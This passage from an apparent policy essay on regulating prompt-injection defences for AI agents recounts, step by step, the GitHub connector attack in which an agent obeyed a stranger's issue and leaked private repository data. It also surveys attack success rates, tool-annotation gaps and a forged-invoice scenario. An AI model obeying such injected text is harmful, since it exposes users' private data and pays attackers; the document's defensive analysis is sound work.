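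- **The model provider** trains the language model and sells access to it.
- **The agent platform** supplies the program that runs the agent's loop, passes text to the model and makes the tool calls. Framework makers, who supply the code libraries for such programs, belong here too.
- **The connector supplier** writes the software that links an agent to a service such as a mailbox.
- **The application developer** combines a model, a platform and some connectors into a product for a particular job.
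- **The deploying organisation** runs the agent on its own data, for its staff or customers.
- **The user** gives the agent tasks and often adds connectors.

One company can fill several roles. Anthropic provides both the Claude models and Claude Desktop, a program to which users can add connectors. Some roles may also be unfilled. When a programmer installs a connector in Claude Desktop at home, there is no deploying organisation, and no application developer chose that combination of tools.

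| Task | Who has the information | Who has the control |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling content by origin | The connector supplier, whose service records who wrote each item and who may read it | The supplier attaches the label, and the platform has to keep it attached |
| Declaring what a tool can do | The connector supplier | The supplier writes the declaration, and the platform decides whether to rely on it |
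| Fixing the plan | The user, who knows the task | The platform or the application developer, who design the loop |
| Enforcing the check before each call | The platform, which handles the results of every tool | The platform; a connector can refuse only calls to itself |
| Writing the policy | The deploying organisation, which knows which data is sensitive | The organisation, if the platform can apply its rules |
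| Approving exceptions | The user, if the prompt shows the exact action | The user, within limits that the platform or the organisation sets |

For most of these tasks, the party with the information needs another party's cooperation. GitHub can tell from its records that a stranger wrote an issue and that a repository is private, but not that the agent has just read a hostile web page through another company's connector. Microsoft's account of information-flow control accordingly divides the work among tools, which label their results; the platform, which carries the labels from one call to the next; and a policy engine, which decides whether each call may run.

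The model provider has no task in the table, because the check has to work even when the model follows an injection.

### The leak through GitHub's connector

In May 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs published an attack on agents that use GitHub's official connector. Its chief technology officer, Luca Beurer-Kellner, was the lead author of the paper on six design patterns. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools. In MCP terms, a connector is a server and the program that calls it is a client.

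Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration with a user who owned a public repository, containing a Pac-Man game, and several private ones:

1. The user connected GitHub's connector to Claude Desktop, which gave the agent access to all the repositories.
2. The attacker opened an issue on the public repository, as anyone may. It asked for information from the owner's other repositories and for the results to go into the public one.
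3. The user asked the agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.
4. The agent read the attacker's issue and then opened the private repositories.
5. It created a pull request in the public repository. This contained the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* concluded that everything was "working as designed". The connector returned only what the user's account could read and created a pull request the account was allowed to create. The model followed a stranger's instruction, but no supplier had promised it wouldn't. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, though Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

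*Exfil through an approved tool*, a page about a project that records what agents do, describes an attack in which the user had approved every tool, so a list of approved tools wouldn't have helped.

Invariant Labs wrote that the server's code had no flaw, and that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by patching it. The defence had to come from the agent system as a whole. The company proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have blocked step 4. To enforce this, somebody has to run software that sees the whole sequence of calls, and Invariant Labs sells such software. Its diagnosis doesn't depend on that interest, since heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported that the demonstration used no bug in the server. The rule would also prevent an agent from copying a fix from one repository to another.

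The security blog flyingpenguin blamed the user in *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*. It argued that basic security hygiene largely removes the vulnerability, because the attack requires someone to give the agent access to all of an organisation's repositories instead of selected ones. With an access token for only the Pac-Man game, the agent would have had nothing to leak. But a programmer who wants help with both public and private code has to grant access to both or change tokens whenever the task changes.

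*Exfil through an approved tool* found no response from GitHub. A member of the public reproduced the attack and reported it on the connector's page in August 2025, but the report expired without an official reply.

### What GitHub changed afterwards

GitHub changed the connector several times. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its hosted version would scan tool calls in public repositories and block any that contained exposed secrets, such as passwords or access tokens. The scan would probably not have blocked the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to emigrate has no recognisable format.

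That December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and hidden markup from issues before the model reads them. This filtering is on by default, but it doesn't stop an attacker who writes in visible text. The same release added an optional lockdown mode for public repositories, which withholds from the model any issues and comments by people without push access (the right to change the code directly). Lockdown mode would have stopped the attack at step 4, because the attacker lacked push access.

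So a connector supplier can do more than Invariant Labs suggested, because it can remove the untrusted input without help from the platform. The agent then can't read strangers' bug reports, which is why DevClass had called an early proposal for this filter crude. In its documentation for Agentic Workflows, GitHub says developers may turn lockdown off for some jobs if the workflow has other safety controls. One of those jobs is sorting issues from all users, which is very similar to what the user in the demonstration had asked for.

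The connector has since gained labels for trust and confidentiality, but a separate service has to enforce them, according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for a piece of the connector's code published in May. In a proposed change to the connector, the developer gokhanarkan labels the results of every issue search as untrusted, because users write the issues, and gives a search across several repositories the strictest confidentiality label of any of those repositories. The connector adds these labels only in Insiders mode, which GitHub (2026) introduced as an opt-in setting for experimental features.

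A platform that read these labels could refuse the public pull request. On a platform that ignores them, the attack would proceed as before.

### A fault in the connector itself

A case from June 2026 shows a different division of responsibility. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) describes a defect in the lockdown mode of GitHub's connector, versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1, that appears when several people share one copy over a network. To decide whether an issue is safe to show, the connector checks whether the repository is private and whether the issue's author has push access. The faulty versions made these checks with the first user's credentials, regardless of who was asking.

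Suppose Alice logs in first and Bob second, and only one of them can see a certain repository. The connector then answers Bob's question based on what Alice can see. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that a wrong answer can send a stranger's text to the model despite the lockdown. If Alice's token expires, the connector's check returns an error for everyone until someone restarts the program.

In this case the supplier promised a filter, but it didn't work. Neither Bob nor his platform could easily have noticed, and only fixing the connector's code removes the defect. Ordinary product liability or a contract could handle such a case by asking which component failed to meet its specification. Nobody would be responsible for the 2025 leak under that test, because no component failed to meet its specification.

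### Tools that declare their own properties

The platform could have refused the pull request if it had known which of the rule's properties each tool had. In *Agents Rule of Two*, Meta suggests that tools declare these properties, so that developers can predict whether a call will succeed, fail or need approval under their policy. Meta mentions MCP as an opportunity to build in this protection. A platform could then add up the properties of all the tools in a session, even if the user had only just connected them.

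MCP already lets suppliers annotate their tools. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains the four hints these annotations can give about a tool's behaviour. Three cover parts of the Rule of Two, and the other only indicates whether a client can safely repeat a call.

| Property | Nearest MCP hint | What the hint leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| [A] Untrustworthy input | The tool deals with outside entities | Whether strangers can write what it returns |
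| [B] Sensitive systems or private data | None | The whole property |
| [C] State changes or external communication | The tool only reads; the tool may destroy something; the tool deals with outside entities | Whether it can send the user's data out |

The omission under [C] can make an accurate declaration dangerous. A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing, so its supplier can truthfully mark it as read-only, but the web address it requests can contain stolen text. The post gives skipping the confirmation dialog as an example of what a client might do with a read-only tool, and doing so here would remove the last obstacle to a leak. A careful platform would also check the hint about outside entities before skipping confirmation.

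Suppliers can also lie in their tools' annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, states that clients "**MUST** consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". When the maintainers were reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. The compromise let each client decide how much weight to give an annotation. According to the blog post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust, so a user who installs a connector is also vouching for its annotations, probably without realising it.

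If a supplier omits the hints, a client should assume that the tool deals with the outside world and may change or destroy things. Many suppliers omit them, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults. A platform must either apply them strictly and interrupt its users often, or treat undeclared tools as safe.

Even a complete and honest declaration describes only one tool. In the blog post's example, the risk of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can do. The post also describes an attack that combined a malicious Google Calendar event, a calendar connector and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The calendar's supplier could not have declared that danger, because it came from the user's choice of tools. If a tool reads both public and private repositories, a fixed declaration also can't show whether a particular result is private. GitHub's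 labels avoid this problem because the connector attaches them to each result.

People at GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, after running into these gaps in their own products. It was still a draft in April 2026, when an interest group formed to discuss it. The group can only make recommendations, according to its charter on the Model Context Protocol site. The protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to 5 October 2026, includes no such annotation.

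### Which duties the protocol imposes

The specification places stricter security duties on connectors (servers) than on clients. Servers must validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise tool outputs. Clients only "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user a call's arguments before sending it. Clients therefore have the weaker duty to stop leaks between connectors, even though they see every connector's results.

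A Model Context Protocol (2025) revision from the previous November also required users to "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Few users could do this in a session with several connectors. *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, a post on a developer's personal site, quotes the same revision's statement that MCP itself can't enforce its security principles.

MCP's current rules also make it hard for a connector to enforce the separation. A connector's list of tools must not change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, so GitHub's connector couldn't remove the pull-request tool from the list because the agent had read a stranger's issue. It could keep the tool on the list and refuse the call, but MCP no longer has sessions at the protocol level, so the connector has no reliable way to link two calls to the same conversation. The platform can link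 them because it runs the conversation, and it can withhold any tool from the model.

### Duties in the official guidance

The Five Eyes guidance divides its advice into four stages, each with a main audience. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners invite parties outside that audience to consult the advice for each stage too when they choose or build products.

| Stage | Main audience | Advice related to separation |
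|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Explicit control flows, separate agents for different functions, and attention to how far each data source deserves trust |
| Development | Developers and vendors | An approved list of tools, and separate roles for agents |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Isolation, fixed constraints on actions, and policies on who owns the risk |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitoring of the agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs |

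Keeping a planner away from untrusted content is a design decision, so this scheme would make developers responsible for it. That is sensible for a finished product, because an operator who buys an email assistant can't easily add the separation. But the operator knows which mailboxes hold sensitive data, and the developer needs that information to write useful policies.

ETSI's baseline standard applies its provisions on limited permissions and adversarial attacks to both developers and operators. Neither can avoid the duty by pointing to the other's role, but when a check is missing, an assessor has no basis for deciding which of them should have built it. The agencies divide these duties more clearly, though their wording is less firm than the standard's.

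Connector suppliers don't fit neatly into either scheme. The Five Eyes guidance treats connectors mainly as third-party components that developers and vendors should verify. In one of its scenarios, a company adds an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent without reviewing the component's privileges, and the agencies attribute the resulting breach to the company's own design and configuration. They recommend that tool descriptions follow a consistent format and avoid persuasive language, but they don't recommend that suppliers label the content their tools return.

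Both schemes are also unsuited to the programmer at home, who is in effect the operator. The SANS and AWS advice that Help Net Security reported has the same limit, since it relies on companies enforcing each person's permissions through the access system they already run, and a private user has no such system.

### Where the main duty could fall

One argument for putting the main duty on platforms is that a platform handles every result and every call, including those of a connector that the user added a minute ago, and can stop any of them. In the GitHub leak, Claude Desktop was the only software that handled the stranger's issue, the private files and the public pull request together. There are also far fewer platforms than applications, so a regulator would have fewer companies to inspect, and one good implementation would protect many products.

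A platform has to rely on others for the labels, though. If users connect tools without them, it must either guess or treat all the tools' results as both untrusted and private. Treating them that way would have stopped the leak, but it would also interrupt a user who combines two harmless tools. Some users would then choose "Always Allow" or move to a platform with fewer prompts. Someone also has to tell the platform that a folder called "Archive" contains medical records.

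**Application developers** know what their agents need to do. The developer of an assistant that answers invoice queries can connect only the tools it needs, set its plans in advance and define narrow formats for its data. The provider of a general platform can't do this, because it doesn't know what its customers will build. But each developer would have to repeat work that took research teams considerable effort, and many developers are small firms without security staff.

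The larger weakness is that a duty on application developers doesn't apply when users assemble the agent themselves. In the GitHub case, nobody had designed a product that combined public issues with private repositories. Even an application that carefully separates untrusted content from privileged actions loses that protection if it accepts new connectors, unless its checks also cover tools its developer has never seen.

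A **shared duty** could divide responsibility according to the table of tasks. Connector suppliers would label what they return and describe their tools truthfully. Platforms would carry the labels, enforce a check and treat anything unlabelled cautiously by default. Application developers would fix the plans, and deploying organisations would write policies for their own data. Each party would be responsible only for what it can know and control, so GitHub would be liable for a broken lockdown filter but not for a platform that ignored its labels. Drafters would have to define precisely how labels pass between companies, because a label gives no protection if the company receiving it can't read it.

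When users connect tools themselves, no developer or organisation is there to keep untrusted content apart from privileged actions, so the platform's defaults have to do it. Those defaults fail if the user adds a tool that can run any command on the computer, because a command can read private files and open its own network connection while the platform records only a single approved call. A rule on platforms would need to require that such tools run in a sandbox with restricted network access, or treat users who turn the sandbox off as responsible for the separation.

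## Arguments for and against a mandate

Whoever carries the duty to build the separation, an authority needs a reason to impose it. The case for a mandate rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can make a language model reliably resistant to prompt injection.
2. Separation limits what an attacker can do, however the model behaves.
3. Without a rule, developers will build too little separation.
4. An assessor can check whether a product has it.

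The conclusion also depends on a judgement that the protection is worth the lost tasks.

### Models that rarely obey injections

The claim that models are inherently confusable, which David C made in December 2025, now faces a stronger objection than it did then. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that "Opus 5 is very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the model's results with OpenAI's admission the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. If the best models now resist nearly every attack, a mandate that makes agents less useful may guard against a weakness that is disappearing.

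Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Some of the tests they report use attacks from Gray Swan, the company that runs the public competition Dziemian and colleagues analysed.

| Model and test | Attacks | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed set of 1,130 | 1, then 15 | 0.2%, then 2.0% |
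| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | The same set | 1, then 15 | 3.1%, then 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, larger Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed set of 1,810 | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | Adaptive, tuned on earlier models | 200 per scenario | 13 of 40 scenarios, or 4 with probes |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | Adaptive, tuned on the test cases | 200 per scenario | 1 of 14 scenarios, with or without probes |
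| Claude Opus 5, browser | Adaptive, from professional testers | 10 per scenario | 11 of 129 scenarios, or none with auto mode |

The Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the others come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Probes inspect each tool result and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks tool calls it labels dangerous.

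Claude's resistance to attacks has improved greatly. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks through a graphical interface had a 78.6% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 by the 200th attempt. Five months later, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 7%, though the two tests may not have used the same attacks.

Repeated attempts still improve an attacker's chances, however. On the fixed benchmark, an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 with 15 attempts as with one. In the coding test, only 0.56% of attempts worked, about 45 out of 8,000, but at least one worked in a third of the scenarios. No attempt succeeded in the browser test, but it covered only 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, so the true share of breakable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, even against attackers no better than those in the test.

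Anthropic points out that the attackers in its tests have advantages that real ones usually lack. They can practise on the test scenarios and try again without being caught. But a real attacker can reach many agents at once by putting one hostile text on a public page. If the text worked on one agent in 500 and 100,000 agents read it, the attacker would capture 200 of them.

Many agents also run on less resistant models. On the benchmark where Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 43.9%. A mandate would cover agents built on either model.

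The premise as worded is too strong, because nobody has shown that models can't become reliable. However, no developer has yet demonstrated reliable resistance to a persistent attacker. This weaker premise is enough to support a rule for actions where one successful attack does serious damage, such as a bank transfer. It gives much less support to a rule for an agent that only sorts bug reports.

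### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

Dongol argues that benchmarks can't show that every attack fails. Supporters of a mandate therefore value the fence theorem, whose proof covers attacks no tester has thought of.

Real products may not meet the proof's conditions, though, and untrusted content can still put false values into permitted actions, as happened with the false price.

Supporters can reply with the narrower claim that separation limits the damage when a defence fails. If a defence inside the model fails, the attacker can use every tool the agent holds, whereas an attacker who fools a quarantined model gets a false value into an action the user had already planned. Separation doesn't make an agent immune, and an authority that promised immunity would mislead buyers. The two defences also work well together, since a more resistant quarantined model returns fewer false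 values.

### Would developers build it anyway?

The history of SQL injection supports both sides. According to David C, people first described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. He fears the same will happen with prompt injection.

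Supporters of a mandate see the history of SQL injection as a decade of avoidable breaches, while opponents see an industry that fixed the problem through better tools. The account of that fix mentions no law requiring parameterised queries. Companies have also begun to offer separation without being legally required to, as Microsoft did with FIDES and OpenAI with Lockdown Mode.

Market incentives strengthen the case for a mandate. Buyers notice immediately when an assistant refuses a task, but they can't see whether its planner reads strangers' email. A developer who adds separation therefore risks making the product look less capable, while buyers can't see the added protection. Model developers do compete on injection resistance, which they can measure and publish, but the most complete separation designs on the market remain experimental and optional. Some of the losses also fall on people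 who never chose the product, such as a client whose records were in the user's mailbox.

Still, developers use separation too little only if its benefits would justify more, and nobody has measured those benefits well. The web surveys found few serious attacks. If the damage stays small, developers who leave separation out may be making the right choice. The case for acting early is that agents will be harder to redesign once companies depend on them, as happened with websites.

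### What an assessor can check

The last premise holds for some rules but not for others. An assessor could check a rule about write permissions or about what the planner reads, but not a rule about capability tags, because the tags depend on facts about a company's data that only the company knows. An opponent may add that an agent could pass by refusing every call, but this is a minor worry because nobody would buy such an agent.

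### When a regulator can measure results

Someone could accept the argument so far and still want the law to leave the design open. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) examines rules of this kind, called performance standards. They state a result and let each firm decide how to achieve it, so firms can choose cheaper methods and adopt new ones without waiting for the rule to change. The approach depends on the regulator's ability to specify, measure and monitor the result.

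In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) also consider how similar the regulated firms are. Where a regulator can easily measure results, they favour performance standards. Where results are hard to measure but the firms are similar, requiring a specific technology may work well. Where results are hard to measure and the firms differ, they suggest requiring each firm to analyse its own risks, plan its controls and keep records that an inspector can read. Food safety rules work this way in many factories.

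A law that named one design pattern would fit many products badly, because agents differ a great deal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied their six patterns to ten kinds of agent, and none suited all ten. The dual-model pattern suited five, more than any other. It was the only one they applied to a software engineering agent, but they didn't use it for a product recommender or a medical chatbot.

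Regulators may struggle to measure whether a mandate reduces harm to users and others, because victims may never learn of the harm. In the invoice attack, for example, the assistant reports that nothing needs attention. Regulators would have to measure how well agents resist attacks in tests and use that as a proxy for harm.

### What a passed test proves

The adaptive attacks on twelve defences showed that a fixed list of attacks is a poor substitute for adaptive testing. Claude Mythos 5's results also differed widely between two tests. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time. In Anthropic's adaptive browser test, with no safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded and attackers got through in 71 of 129 scenarios. The tasks differed too, so the fixed list may not fully explain the gap, but a buyer of a browser agent would have learned very little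 from a certificate based on the benchmark.

Fixed tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models were at or near that score, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests for the same reason. Developers can reach this point without cheating, by training against the kind of attack the test uses. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and Astra then resisted 99.79% of attempts in the company's GPT-Red evaluation of indirect injection. This result is good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that Astra would resist attackers who use other methods.

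An outcome-based rule would do better to specify an adaptive attacker and a number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues define a suitable measure, the attack resistance rate after k adaptive attempts:

ARR@k = (scenarios in which attempts 1 to k all fail) ÷ (all scenarios).

They report it for k = 150. Their attacking system has eight teams of two agents, and each agent is allowed 20 attempts, so the system can make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

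A regulator could require a high ARR@150, but confirming it would take a large test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of scenarios break, an assessor needs about 300 scenarios with no breaks, which at 150 attempts each means 45,000 failed attempts. Anthropic's largest adaptive test had 129 scenarios. A big laboratory could run such a test, but it would be expensive for a small firm, which may have to repeat it whenever its model supplier releases an update.

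The measure also fixes the number of attempts but not the attacker's skill, so a product that resists this year's attacker may fail against next year's. One remedy is to keep renewing the attacks. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed drew 272,000 attempts, and they planned to update it every quarter to keep the results current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a three-week contest against the software that runs agents in real products. NIST, whose centre for AI standards helped publish the competition's results, considers such contests a unique way to assess security under pressure from attackers.

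A certificate based on them would need an expiry date. Developers might reasonably complain that they could lose it without changing anything, but the agent would have become less secure because attackers had improved.

### Freezing a design and complying on paper

A prescriptive rule avoids these measurement problems but can become outdated. Suppose an authority had required every agent to run CaMeL in 2025. When Peters-Gill and colleagues broke CaMeL in multi-agent systems a year later, developers could have adopted the fix, multi-CaMeL, only if the rule's wording allowed it. Standards bodies can revise their documents, usually faster than legislatures can change laws. The NCSC is already retiring its import pattern for gateways, a much older technology than AI agents.

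Early rules can also favour the companies that helped shape them. Several of the designs come from firms that sell agents or security products. If a law adopted one firm's message format, that firm's rivals would have to use it.

Compliance in form only may be the greater danger, because it can happen even under a well-drafted rule. A vendor could truthfully claim to meet the baseline Cheng and Tsao recommend while shipping the configuration from their experiment, in which they let suspicious summaries through to measure the leaks.

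Rules on approval and labelling can lead to the same problem. A developer can comply on paper by asking the user to confirm every message, or by marking the whole company mailbox as trusted. A developer might do either without bad faith, because each is the easiest way to meet the rule.

### Between a named design and a bare result

Authorities have options between the two extremes, and can combine them.

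Guidance can require a property of the system without naming a design. The guiding principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, that untrusted input must be unable to trigger consequential actions, is already close to a legal provision. An assessor can check a property by reading code and configuration, so the result doesn't depend on how skilled current attackers are. Requiring a property also allows designs that nobody has invented yet. The difficulty is then in defining "consequential" and "trigger".

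A mandate can also require more of agents whose actions have more serious consequences. An agent that drafts text for its user might need only logging, one that edits files might need a way to undo the edits, and one that moves money might need full separation. Tallam and Miller proposed checks along these lines for CaMeL. Tiers avoid imposing separation on tasks that don't need it, but the guidance would have to set them by session rather than by tool. In the GitHub leak, reading an issue, reading a repository and opening a pull request were each routine and did damage only in combination.

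Under "comply or explain", a developer follows the rule or states publicly why not. British listed companies have followed their corporate governance code on this basis since the 1990s. It works there to the extent that shareholders read the explanations and can vote against the directors. A government department buying 50,000 licences might read an explanation of an email assistant's architecture, but a home user won't. This approach therefore suits procurement better than consumer law.

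European product law offers a fourth possibility. The law states essential requirements, and a separate technical standard describes one way to meet them. A manufacturer who follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat the product as compliant unless they have evidence against it. Other methods remain legal, but the manufacturer has to prove that they work. For agents, the law could state the required property and the standard could describe a dual-model design with capability tags. Engineers could then revise the standard without reopening the law. Many firms would still choose the recognised design because it is easier to defend, which would partly freeze designs in place. EN 304 223 can't currently serve as such a standard because it isn't tied to a law and doesn't describe a separation design.

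### The card industry's customised approach

Payment security has combined several of these ideas since 2022. PCI DSS is the standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. Version 4.0 gave each business two ways to meet most requirements. The business can take the defined approach, where it does what the requirement says and the assessor follows a published test, or the customised approach, where it designs its own control to meet the requirement's stated objective.

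A business that designs its own control has to document it, analyse the risk, test that the control works and monitor it afterwards. The assessor then has to devise a test for that particular control, and can't be someone who helped to design it. This route is meant for organisations with mature risk management, and businesses that assess themselves by questionnaire can't use it. A few of the standard's requirements allow no alternative, such as the ban on keeping card security codes after a payment has gone through.

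A rule for AI agents could copy this structure. A small developer would follow a prescribed design, such as a planner that never reads untrusted text. A large platform could use a newer design if it proved that the design met the same objective. The rule would ban some actions outright, perhaps including unattended payments to an account that appears only in a stranger's message.

The precedent shows that an industry can use both routes at once. It is weaker evidence of how well they would work for agents, because card data is unusually easy to define. A card number has a fixed length and a check digit, so software can find it. Private data has no such format, and software can't use format to tell a stranger's text from a colleague's.

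### Three sample clauses

The clauses below use the terms "untrusted content" and "privileged action" in the sense they have had throughout. A prescriptive clause might read:

> The agent shall finalize its plan of tool calls before any model reads untrusted content. Only a model without tools may read that content, and it may return only values of a type that the plan declares.

An outcome-based clause might read:

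> An independent assessor shall test the agent as sold in 300 scenarios unknown to the developer. An adaptive attacker shall have 150 attempts in each scenario. The agent shall take no privileged action that its user did not authorise.

A property-based clause might read:

> Untrusted content shall not trigger a privileged action unless the user's request, or a written policy for the content's source, already allows that action. It shall not set the recipient, amount or target of a privileged action unless code has checked the value against a record or limit that the content's author cannot change, or the user has approved the exact action. Software other than a language model shall enforce both rules.

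| Agent | Clause | Permits | Forbids | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Prescriptive | A planned loop that drafts and sends a reply to each sender | Doing whatever the manager's email asks | Whether free text is a declared type |
| | Outcome-based | Any design that passes, even an undivided one | A design that forwards private mail even once in the test | Whether the user authorised a reply that the sender dictated |
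| | Property-based | Automatic replies to addresses on file | Unapproved messages to an address found only in an email | What the body of a reply may contain |
| Coding agent reading public issues | Prescriptive | Sorting issues into set categories | Most repairs, because the steps depend on the report | Whether a planned loop of edits and tests counts as fixed |
| | Outcome-based | Repairs by any design that passes | Opening private repositories because an issue says so | Whether a subtly flawed repair is unauthorised |
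| | Property-based | A pull request in the repository the user named | Opening private repositories because an issue says so | Whether code that the issue suggested is safe |
| Shopping browser agent | Prescriptive | A program complete before the first page loads | A planner that reads pages, like Chrome's | Whether screen coordinates are a declared type |
| | Outcome-based | Any design that passes, possibly including Chrome's | Purchases the user didn't ask for | Whether the user authorised a purchase from a worse seller |
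| | Property-based | Purchases from listed sellers within a spending limit | Purchases that only a second model has checked | Which clicks are privileged actions |
| Invoice-paying agent | Prescriptive | Paying any account number in the right format | Adding a payment because an invoice asks for one | What to do with an invoice that fits no planned branch |
| | Outcome-based | Any design that rejects every forged invoice in the test | Paying an attacker in any scenario | Whether "pay the invoices" authorises a forged one |
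| | Property-based | Paying an account on file, up to the amount ordered | Paying a new account without approval | Whether the account on file is genuine |

The invoice attack on the email assistant fails under the prescriptive and property-based clauses because nobody planned or allowed a search for the bank's messages. It fails under the outcome-based clause only if the assessor's scenarios are similar enough to the attack to reveal the weakness. The property-based clause makes the assistant somewhat less convenient, because a new supplier's address isn't on file and so the first reply to each one needs approval.

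The clauses differ most in how useful they leave the coding agent. The prescriptive clause would end most automatic repair of bugs that strangers report. The outcome-based clause allows it in principle, but Opus 5 alone would probably fail the test, because attacks succeeded in 4 of 40 coding scenarios with probes switched on and 200 attempts in each. The property-based clause allows the repair and protects the private repositories. None of the clauses covers a report that persuades the agent to write insecure code. To address that, a drafter would have to require a review before anyone merged the change.

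A user who asks the shopping agent for "a blue T-shirt" has arguably authorised any blue T-shirt, including an overpriced one that a fake review recommended. An assessor applying the outcome-based clause would have to decide what the user had authorised in each scenario, and two assessors might disagree. Under the property-based clause, the assessor would ask about the seller and the limit, and those questions are easier to answer. Chrome's critic would not satisfy this clause on its own, because the critic is a language model, but a confirmation screen that showed the exact item, seller and price would.

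The prescriptive clause fails outright for the invoice-paying agent. Suppose an attacker sends a forged invoice for €4,800 in the name of a real supplier, with a new account number. The agent has a fixed plan to extract the amount and account number from each invoice and then pay. A quarantined model without tools reads the invoice and returns both values in the correct format. The agent then pays the attacker while fully complying with the clause.

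Under the property-based clause, code compares the account with the supplier's record, finds a mismatch and prompts the user. The comparison also catches mistakes that involve no attacker. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, which combined ambiguous instructions with complicated permissions, Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3% even under its default confirmation policy. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner would do little to prevent such errors.

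The comparison works only if the record is correct. If a clerk updated the supplier's account number last month after reading an email, the number on file may already be the attacker's. The company would have to confirm such changes through another channel, for instance by calling the supplier on a phone number it had before the email arrived.
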